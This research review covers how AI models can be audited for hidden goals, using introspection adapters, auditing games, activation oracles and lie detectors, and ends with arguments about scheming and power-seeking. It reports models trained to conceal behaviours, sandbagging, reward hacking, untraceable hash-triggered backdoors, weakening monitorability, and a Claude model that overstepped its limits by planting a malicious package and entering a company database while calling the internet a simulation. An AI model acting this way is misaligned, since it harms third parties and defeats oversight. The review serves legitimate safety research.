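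This adapter learns how each copy differs from a shared original, but developers mostly want to know about the model they already have. Shenoy and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with each of two AuditBench models as the original. One gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The models reported the behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when it was added after the adapter had been trained, and in 8% and 10% when it had been in the original model throughout.

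Those figures are still better than the 0% these models scored without an adapter, which suggests that a report does not depend entirely on a contrast with the original model. But a developer would have to pick out the correct reports from many false ones. When the researchers attached the adapter to an original model, many of its reports were made up, based on behaviours from the training set.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found it hard to predict when the introspection adapter would work. With the adapter, a model that inserted French phrases answered every question correctly at least once, but a model that switched entirely to French after a trigger never answered correctly. They instead train a new adapter for each model. They measure how the model's activations on its own training data differ from those on neutral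 text, then train the adapter to keep this difference present while the model answers questions about itself.

The researchers tested both methods on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without. On average, the new method produced at least one correct answer in five attempts for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. False behaviours appeared in 29% of the new method's answers, compared with 59% of the introspection adapter's. In one model, correct reports were rare until the model had learned the behaviour, so the adapter was not just summarising the training data. The method still needs the training data, and the researchers have not tried it on behaviours learned through reinforcement learning.

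### Reporting habits but not the goal behind them

An open replica of Anthropic's model with the hidden goal of satisfying reward models' biases has been built on Llama 3.3 70B. It has 52 habits that the invented biases supposedly reward, such as mentioning countries' populations where they are irrelevant. Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions about itself. It reported two of the habits without the introspection adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a habit it had acquired through generalisation rather than direct training. None of its answers stated that it was trying to earn high scores from a reward model.

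This is fairly close to what people mean by a dark subconscious, since the model can list some of its habits but does not name the motive that connects them. The list would still help an auditor, who might work out the motive from it. But it is much harder to predict the other 36 habits, or what the model would do in a situation that rewards a new one, from the 16 habits alone than from the motive.

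The adapter may have missed the motive because the researchers had trained it to name one behaviour per model, so it never had to find a common cause. Dietz and colleagues had more success with the same replica. They trained an adapter that stays off while the model writes a response and is then switched on to review it. To create the training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared responses to neutral prompts with responses to prompts that encouraged misbehaviour, and wrote first-person reviews of them. None of these examples contained the replica's biases.

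The replica could report its goal when the adapter was on. It flagged 96.6% of responses that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of the rest. Without the adapter, it never reported exploiting one. Ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on the invented biases, flagged 46.1% of the same responses. Many of the replica's written reviews also explained the motive, such as "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". When the researchers switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and told the replica to talk about itself, it often reported having reward-model biases and listed some.

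The replica had probably read about its biases before it learned to deny them, an advantage that a naturally misaligned model might lack. Its training included invented documents, and many of the reviews mention a fictional Oxford study by name, presumably because the model had read about it. A model that acquires a drive through thousands of small rewards for looking successful may have no such text to remember. The experiment is good evidence that training can overcome a learned denial, but weak evidence that it can get a model to report a drive it has never seen described.

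The adapter from Dietz and colleagues also did very badly at detecting fabricated statistics unless they had trained it on that fault. They suggest that a model can make up a number without representing it as false, much as Claude claimed to have calculated a cosine.

### A separate observer that shares the model's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, rewards a model for describing itself accurately rather than for admitting faults. The researchers added a third role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B's usual roles of user and assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and can use the activations behind its answers, but it talks about the assistant in the third person. Because the assistant never sees what the observer says, the researchers could train the observer purely for accuracy, without also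 training it to be agreeable or consistent with what the assistant had said.

The first stage used about 50,000 examples. In half, the observer predicted something about the assistant's response before seeing it, and the researchers based the correct answer on five real responses. In the other half, the researchers told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer answered a question about the response without seeing that instruction.

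In a second stage, the observer could reason before answering. The researchers described a change to a prompt, and the observer estimated the probability, p, that the assistant would then behave in a certain way. In simplified form, its reward was

R = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is how often the assistant behaved that way in ten real attempts. The reward is highest when p equals y, so a flattering prediction gets a lower reward than an accurate one. This is close to adding a loss for the mismatch between a model's predictions and its behaviour.

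They tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour: giving in to a user's opinion, giving false answers to questions with a dangerous context, reward hacking, making false claims such as being human, and letting irrelevant values affect a numerical estimate. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case of the behaviour gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

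| Who judges the assistant's behaviour | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, trained on similar data to report on itself | 0.877 |
| The assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| The original assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
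| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The paper's text gives 0.684 for Inkling-Small, but its detailed results for that model go no higher than 0.663. The scores in the table are all for answers given without reasoning. When the observer reasoned first, it scored 0.719 before the second stage and 0.823 after. The researchers suspect this lower score comes mainly from making the observer state a single probability, which is a coarser measure than the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer.

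The last two rows test for privileged access, as Binder and colleagues did when they trained GPT-4o on facts about Llama. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super are larger than Qwen and learned from the same facts about it, but they don't share its weights. Their much lower scores suggest that the observer was using something in Qwen's own network and not just the training data.

But both did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training on Qwen's behaviour. They may be poor at judging transcripts, or the training may have made them worse at it, so the gap between them and the observer probably overstates the benefit of sharing weights. GLM-5.3 trained on the same data would be a better comparison. As in the earlier test, some of the observer's advantage may also come from resemblance alone.

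The observer doesn't seem to use all the information in the network either. In another test, it answered multiple-choice questions about a response that the assistant had not yet given, and got 63% right. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, got 71% right.

### Willingness and knowledge

Much of the observer's advantage over a follow-up question may come from the assistant's unwillingness to report information. General honesty training, which used examples of honest behaviour and was not aimed at teaching the assistant facts about itself, raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.864, about two-thirds of the way to the observer's score. Differences in AUROC can't be cleanly divided between causes, but this result suggests that the assistant could already have reported much of what it left out.

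Some of the remaining gain may come from the observer knowing things the assistant doesn't. The observer had its largest leads on giving in to users and on shifted estimates, where it had to say what the assistant would have answered if the prompt had been different. Even an assistant willing to report its behavior might not know that. The observer did slightly worse than the best alternative on false answers to questions with a dangerous context, where the assistant had shown in other samples that it knew a different answer.

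In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that training can give a model access to information about itself. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. They derived the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before this training. A second loss term kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but the behaviour still drifted slightly, so some of the explanations became outdated.

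When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though its training examples described the old behaviour. The researchers also trained a model to answer nonsense questions without training it on any explanations of those answers. In 90.5% of cases, it still correctly described how the hint had affected its answers. It had apparently learned to draw on its own behaviour, and had not just memorised facts about it.

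The researchers also found signs of this inside the network. They replaced some of the model's activations with those from other questions, and the changes that affected its answers tended to affect its explanations in the same direction (correlation 0.89). Without the term that limited drift, the correlation was 0.53, and the model's explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. So the right training can make a report depend more on the process it describes.

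A model can learn to explain its own behaviour even if some of its training explanations are wrong. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the share of training explanations that matched the model's current behaviour. The connection between the model's explanations and its behaviour formed when at least 70% matched, but its explanations became inaccurate when 60% or fewer did. Developers could therefore miss some of a model's bad behaviour and still teach it to describe itself. But if they trained it mostly on descriptions of the model they had hoped to make, they might prevent the connection from forming.

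The model also had an easier task than finding a hidden motive. Every question named the hint, so the model had to report only whether that hint had influenced it. Developers would have to suspect a hidden objective before they could ask the same kind of question about it.

### Reports that nobody can check during training

In all of these methods, developers can reward a report only if they have some way to tell whether it is true. They have a correct answer for behaviour they planted or can measure, but not for a flaw that nobody has noticed. Training could therefore make a model very good at reporting known kinds of flaw without helping it report other kinds.

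The experiments show that this limit is not absolute. Training GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers to school questions also led it to reveal secret objectives. Dietz and colleagues trained one version of their adapter without any examples about reward hacking, sycophancy or related faults, and its overall accuracy on the replica was still 96.0%. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models of a kind that attackers could make, trained to answer harmful requests in cipher. Their adapter's training had included no encrypted messages, but when another model summarised its reports, it identified that the models had stopped refusing such requests in 57.8% of attempts.

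Still, the training examples influence what a model reports. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged". The adapter's reports often described these models as answering certain kinds of question wrongly unless given a password, which was how sandbagging worked in the adapter's training examples but not in these two models. When the researchers added models with benign behaviours to the training set, reports of one group of harmful behaviours in AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%.

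False alarms make an unexpected report hard to interpret. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from the two sandbagging models contained a claim of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from similar models that did not sandbag. A single claim multiplies the odds of sandbagging by about 2.1. If one model in 100 sandbags, one such claim raises the probability that a given model is sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%. To draw a conclusion, developers would need many answers and a good estimate of how often models that do not sandbag make the same claim.

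The tests also cannot cover behaviours that researchers don't know about, because researchers can score a report only if they know the truth. They instead use known behaviours that were left out of the method's training. Most of these were recent additions to a finished model and easy to describe in a sentence. The experiment with behaviours already in the original model is probably the closest to what developers face, and only 8% and 10% of answers in it reported the behaviour. The Transluce researchers have not yet tested their observer on models with implanted hidden objectives.

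Developers can partly get around the problem by checking a report after the model makes it. If a model says that it gives worse advice to a certain group of users, developers can test this even if nobody had suspected it before. The report only has to be right often enough to be worth testing. It is harder to act on a model's silence, because the model may still have a hidden objective. The sycophant answered 100 questions without stating its goal.

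## Errors that neither the model nor outside auditors can find

When a model does not name its goal, outside auditors can still look for it by watching the model in many situations, searching its training data and examining its activations. Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a flaw and other people try to find it without being told what it is.

### Auditing games

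In the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of satisfying reward models' biases. Three of the four teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. One failure is weak evidence about the value of access, but the training data included documents describing the biases, so the teams that could search it had a large advantage.

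In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a harder game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The investigators tried ten methods, including questioning the models, probing their activations and training them further. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of the ten reliably identified the underperforming models, although their own introspection adapter later detected a weak signal.

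Human teams can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to study, all from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or growing defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, and trained four models to show each one. Two of the four learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way.

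The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated questioner first got them to confess, and another model rewrote their answers to remove anything revealing. Both models in each pair learned to imitate the rewritten answers, and training also penalised one of them for the original confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It needed one correct guess out of ten to succeed.

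| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A vector added to the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many answers whose opening words another AI had written | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

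The best of these tools came close to the introspection adapter's 59%, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than Shenoy and colleagues reported.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and then imitated the rewritten answers, but only 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and been through the harsher training against confession. On the latter models, nine of the 12 tools led to a lower success rate than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is discouraging, because a tendency learned through reinforcement learning probably resembles one learned from demonstrations more than one learned from documents.

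Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. In the model that faked solutions to programming problems, a tool that reads features from activations found one for the input and output formats of such problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The vector meant to increase honesty often made models confess to misalignment they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

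A more capable investigator would probably do better. But researchers had added one narrow flaw to each finished model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think such flaws may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

We also can't use the success rates to estimate how many natural flaws auditors miss, because researchers planted every flaw in AuditBench. Two independent audits of the same model could give a rough estimate. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including ten that the first also found. The second audit found half of the first audit's 20 flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total, and both audits missed about five. But this calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it would not count any flaw that neither audit could ever find.

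### Tools that answer questions about activations

Activation oracles are an attempt to question a network without relying on the character it presents to users. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take activations from the model under study and insert them into a second copy of the same model, which they have trained to answer questions about them. At each placeholder word in the oracle's prompt, they compute

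h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that word and v is the activation from the other model. The formula scales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The oracle learns from about a million examples to answer questions about another model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after a passage. None of the examples come from models with added behaviours. But when Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that hinted at a secret word without saying it, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. They warn that oracles often guess wrongly and give no sign of low confidence.

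Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested these oracles further in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They gave a Qwen model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle what the model was about to answer. The oracle kept suggesting 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. In another test, they used phrases such as "That means we only need to", which the model had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact. The model's internal state differed between the two situations, but the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

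The oracle seems to have reconstructed the nearby text and answered from it. An oracle can therefore confabulate about another model much as a model confabulates about itself. But it can also detect things that the text doesn't reveal. When the researchers weakly pushed the model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle picked up the change before it showed in the model's writing.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that some of the bad results came from the way researchers had scored the answers. On a test of whether a model was giving in to a user, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no". But it leaned less towards "no" when the model really was giving in, and ranking the cases by how far it leaned gave an AUROC of 0.83. Asking repeatedly also helped. On the secret-word test, single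 answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least 80% of the attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases still had an answer. Checking for agreement can't remove a consistent mistake, such as when an oracle answers "12" every time.

Training an oracle directly on the suspect model can teach the oracle not to report what that model hides. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on an ordinary model and then applied them to altered copies, but developers who suspect their own model may have no clean version to train on. In *When activation oracles learn not to read* (2026), researchers trained oracles on models that hid one of five words. Each oracle became worse at reporting the word its own model hid, though it still reported other words. Its wrong answers were usually confident. A probe could still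 find the hidden word in the oracle's activations, so the oracle had read the word but learned not to say it.

The experiment used one small model and artificial secrets, but it is still a reason for caution about any tool made from the model under study. That includes natural language autoencoders, a newer method from Anthropic (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Nobody seems to have tested them for the same problem.

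### Why lie detectors miss sincere errors

Lie detectors miss sincere errors because they are designed to detect statements that a model represents as false. For the same reason, researchers can test a detector properly only on models that believe the opposite of what they say. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has learned to call the sky green may believe it, or may produce the words without representing them as true or false.

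Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that state a belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One has learned to assume that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but answers no when asked whether it knows the user's gender. The researchers tried several detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. The scores below are the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

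| What the detector uses | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. Selection like this is hard to avoid, because researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they have some other way to find out what it believes. Every lie in the test is therefore one that somebody could already detect.

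In an appendix, Cooney and colleagues examine Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of the models used in auditing games. The unmodified Llama said that it had a hidden objective, though it had none. It also confessed to four of the AuditBench behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of answers, though it had not been trained in any of them. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues had taken their models' early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours, but Llama's false confessions weaken that inference.

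The appendix also covers the Llama replica with the goal of satisfying reward models. The replica answered no to eight of the eleven yes-or-no questions about this hidden goal, though the true answer to each was yes. It agreed that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". Ordinary Llama had also answered yes to two of the three questions the replica got right, so those two answers reveal very little. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the replica may be unable to introspect its objective. If so, its denials were not lies, and a lie detector that did not flag them was working correctly. The replica did report the goal after Dietz and colleagues trained an adapter for that purpose, so the information was in the network, but this doesn't show that it played any part in the original denials.

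Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. One of these properties is models' need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

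When a model reasons this way, a judge has less to read, and so does the model itself if someone later gives it the transcript and asks why it acted as it did.

### What logic rules out

Some errors about oneself are unavoidable. If a model must answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", either answer is false. A diagonal argument generalizes this. Suppose a system has a built-in predictor that announces which of two options the system will choose. If someone adds a rule that makes the system always choose the other option, the predictor will always be wrong, however good it is. So no system can be guaranteed to predict all its own choices correctly if it can look up the prediction and act against it.

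An outsider could still predict the system perfectly, as long as they didn't tell it the prediction. The argument also applies only to systems that act contrary to the predictions they are given about themselves. A model that tends to skip the hard part of a task doesn't follow such a rule, so logic doesn't prevent it from knowing about the tendency.

Outside checkers have limits too. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "attack". Take any program Q, and write a new one that runs Q, discards its output, and prints "attack" if Q finishes. By checking the new program, we would learn whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure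 can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works on all programs, but it does not rule out verifying a particular program, such as a language model. For example, we can prove that a program that only prints "hello" will never print "attack". A language model is also more limited than the programs in the theorem. Its weights are fixed, its input has a maximum length, and it does a bounded amount of computation for each word it produces. It therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, and in principle someone could run every one and record the probabilities of its answers. An agent that can store files and run code is more like a general program, but its computer still has finite memory.

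It may also seem impossible for a system to contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Self-reproducing programs avoid this regress by using the same piece of text twice. The following instruction does it in English:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

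Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with an exact copy of it. Programmers can use the same trick to write a program that can examine all of its own code. But a complete description may be of little use without a way to understand it. Developers have a complete description of every model they train, the file of its weights, and they still can't tell from it what the model values.

### The cost of checking everything

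In practice, the number of possible inputs makes it hopeless to run them all. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reads 1,000 of them, the number of possible inputs is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. If every atom had tested a billion billion inputs per second since the universe began, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁶ inputs. Modern models can also read inputs far longer than 1,000 tokens.

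If testers try a model on n random cases that are representative of how people will use it and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that bound is about 0.03%, which would still allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The bound doesn't apply to situations that the sample left out, such as a prompt that contains a secret password or a real opportunity to seize power.

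An attacker could make a trigger almost impossible to find by using a hash function, which turns any text into a number. The number is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to turn back into the text. The attacker could add a rule that makes an AI system obey them whenever the hash of a message matches a stored number. Because the system contains only the number and not the message, even an auditor who discovered the rule could not work out which message triggers it, although they could delete the rule. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a rule by accident.

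People don't need to test every input if they understand how something works. Nobody has tried a pocket calculator on every pair of numbers, but engineers can show that its circuit adds correctly. How far researchers can do the same for language models depends on how well they can understand how the models work.

### Arvan's argument about future defection

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks outside auditors can never get enough evidence to tell whether a model is aligned. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, he compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Every observation before that date fits both functions equally well. Arvan concludes that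 no research could have determined in advance which one a model had learned. He thinks the same is true of any alignment test, since no test has ever given a model real power over humanity.

Arvan is right that past behaviour does not logically guarantee future behaviour, but this is true of everything. All the evidence that bread is nourishing also fits the theory that it will later become poisonous. Arvan proposes controlling AI as we control people, through the police, the military and social incentives, but our evidence that those work is also finite.

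We normally dismiss the theory about bread because it is needlessly complicated. Bayes' rule makes this reply more precise. Let A be the honest function, B the function that defects later, and E the evidence so far:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)]

Both functions predict the evidence equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The evidence therefore doesn't change their relative probability, but they may not have been equally probable to begin with. A function that specifies one particular midnight is more complicated than one that doesn't, and nothing in training favours that midnight over any other.

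This reply works well against any particular date, but there are a great many possible dates, and their probabilities add up. It is weaker still against a system whose goal differs from the one its developers intended, and which behaves well only while it is too weak to achieve that goal. Such a system doesn't need to store an arbitrary date, because its good behaviour follows from its goal and its situation, so it may be about as simple as an honest system. Arvan seems mainly worried about this kind of system, which simplicity alone doesn't rule out.

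Researchers can also look at the mechanism. Two networks may behave identically until midnight, but the one that will defect needs a way to detect that midnight has passed. If it has no clock, it must get the time from its input, and testers can give it a false one. A fake opportunity to seize power is harder to make convincing, because models often recognise tests. But if a model would respond differently to a real opportunity, its network must compute something that distinguishes the two, and researchers can inspect that network before a real opportunity arises.

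Arvan answers that interpretability research also relies on a tiny sample of situations. That is true of studies that record activations on selected inputs, but the weights can be examined in full, and they determine what the model would do in every situation. Nobody understands the weights well enough to predict all of this behaviour. Arvan's argument is a good reason to distrust a safety case based only on good behaviour, but it does not show that understanding the weights this well is impossible.

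### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers who don't understand what a network knows could train another network to explain it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains how this could fail even with unlimited training data. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model of the vault might include the theft, but people watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

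The developers then train a reporter, which reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for cases where they are sure what is correct. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. One answers according to the AI's own model of what is happening. The other predicts what a person watching the screen would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when people are fooled, and people can't supply correct training answers in those cases.

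Researchers could try to favour the honest translator by penalising reporters that are slow or complicated. But if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, translating its knowledge might be harder than predicting what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, but for each method they considered, they could describe a situation in which it might fail. This does not mean that training would usually produce the bad reporter.

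Activation oracles have a similar problem, because the answers they are trained on also come from what people or other AI systems can establish. Transluce's observer partly avoids this problem, but only for behaviour that someone can measure.

Even a perfect reporter could miss some hidden values. It could reveal a goal that the network represents, including one the Assistant character couldn't state. But the network may not represent a disposition that has never been active. The reporter would then have nothing to reveal, and developers would have to predict the disposition from the weights or provoke it in a test.

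### Which errors are out of reach

Very few errors are impossible to find in principle. How a model with fixed weights would respond to a given input is a definite fact, which someone can discover by running it. The exceptions are things that are not yet facts about the model, such as a value it would acquire only from training data that nobody has written.

| Error | Can the model find it? | Can outsiders find it? |
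|---|---|---|
| Claude's false account of how it adds | Not when someone simply asks | Yes, and they have |
| Predictions by a system built to defy them | Not reliably, as a matter of logic | Yes, if they keep their own prediction from it |
| Bad behaviour after one rare, unknown input | Probably not | In principle, but perhaps not with any method they have |
| A value that later training will create | It can only guess | They can only guess |

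Most of the errors that should worry developers belong in the third row. These errors can be analysed in principle but not in practice, and what is practical changes over time. Ten methods failed to identify AISI's underperforming models in 2025, but a new one picked up a signal from them the following year. Errors can also become harder to find, as happens when models no longer need to write down their reasoning.

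## How dangerous such misalignment is and whether models should be told of it

Alexa Pan argues in *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* that a model unaware of its bad values can still be dangerous, because it can have a reason to seek power before it knows what it wants and can do serious harm without planning to. Pan is responding to the objection that such a model might be less dangerous than one that knows about its bad values, since it has no secret aim to plan for or hide.

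### Seeking power without knowing what for

People who worry about scheming usually imagine an AI that behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it, then uses its position to pursue a goal of its own. Pan points out that the AI needn't be sure what that goal is. It could reason that if it turns out to have some long-term goal, it will be glad to have gained power, and that otherwise it loses nothing by doing well in training. Similarly, someone who suspects they may want children one day might freeze their eggs now.

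This reasoning is a bet. Let p be the probability, by the AI's own estimate, that it has such a goal. Let G be what it would gain from power in that case, and C what seeking power would cost, by its other values, if it has no such goal. The bet is worth taking when

p · G > (1 − p) · C

If C is zero, any p above zero is enough. But an AI that cares about honesty would object to deceiving its developers, so its C would be above zero. If it thought there was a 5% chance that it had such a goal, G would have to be more than 19 times C. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI with few other commitments. An AI that is mostly decent but unsure of itself might do better to ask its developers to check.

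An AI unaware of its misalignment might soon infer it after catching itself cheating. Pan thinks this is plausible, but notes that copies of a model may not share memories, and that cheating on a task is weak evidence that a model would seize power. Developers can also hinder this inference with inoculation prompts that tell the model its bad behaviour does not make it misaligned.

An AI with poor self-knowledge could still be good at strategy, hacking or persuasion. Pan concedes that if an AI has had no chance to study its own goals, its developers' controls are probably working to some extent. An AI unaware of its goals may also take less care to hide what it has done. But it can't confess goals it doesn't know about, and monitors that read its reasoning may find no incriminating plans.

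### Harm without concealment

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

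In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, after spending much of the session looking for an email address or phone number to register with. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install suspicious software to examine it. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

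In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model what its tools had returned, one item at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

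It is unclear whether the model believed its own account. When researchers paused the transcript shortly after it committed to the plan, the model admitted in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. Across the session, it admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

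Anthropic has also become more cautious about inferring a model's beliefs from what it says. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first account of three of the incidents, attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that the targets were part of the simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

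Another experiment suggests that the stated belief was not the main factor. Researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added evidence that its target was real. The share of its reasoning that acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it still acted against outside systems about 45% of the time, as before. When they added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

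This case shows that a model can do real damage without a plan to deceive anyone. The model's excuses also misled an AI monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning behind them, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The case is not a clear example of a model that is wrong about its values, though, because the model's false statements were about its surroundings.

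The finding about concealment covers only these four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

### How unplanned misbehaviour could grow worse

Greenblatt has not seen the tendency towards apparent success lead to arbitrarily extreme acts, but thinks it would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. In the future the Redwood Research essay calls "Slopolis", capable AIs do poor work that looks good wherever work is hard to check, possibly without knowing that it is poor. Developers expect to hand much of their safety research to AIs, and such research is especially hard to check. A generation of models with no wish for power could then fail to align the next one, perhaps without anyone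 noticing in time. Greenblatt thinks that, around the time AI fully automates AI research, this is more likely than widespread blatant cheating.

An appendix to the essay, mostly by Alex Mallen, describes a more direct path. Companies may start training models on real projects that last for months, partly to fix faults users complain about. This training could reward models for tricks that go unnoticed for longer and on a larger scale, including tampering with the code that trains them. A model that had come to care about success in this broader sense might find that taking control from people was the most reliable way to achieve it.

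Punishment could push in the same direction. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes developers repeatedly catching some misbehaviour and training against it, with each round making the model more careful not to get caught. Greenblatt adds that companies keep the training methods whose models behave well with users, even if the training itself still rewards cheating. A schemer would do well under these conditions by gaming its training and behaving well elsewhere, but so would other kinds of model.

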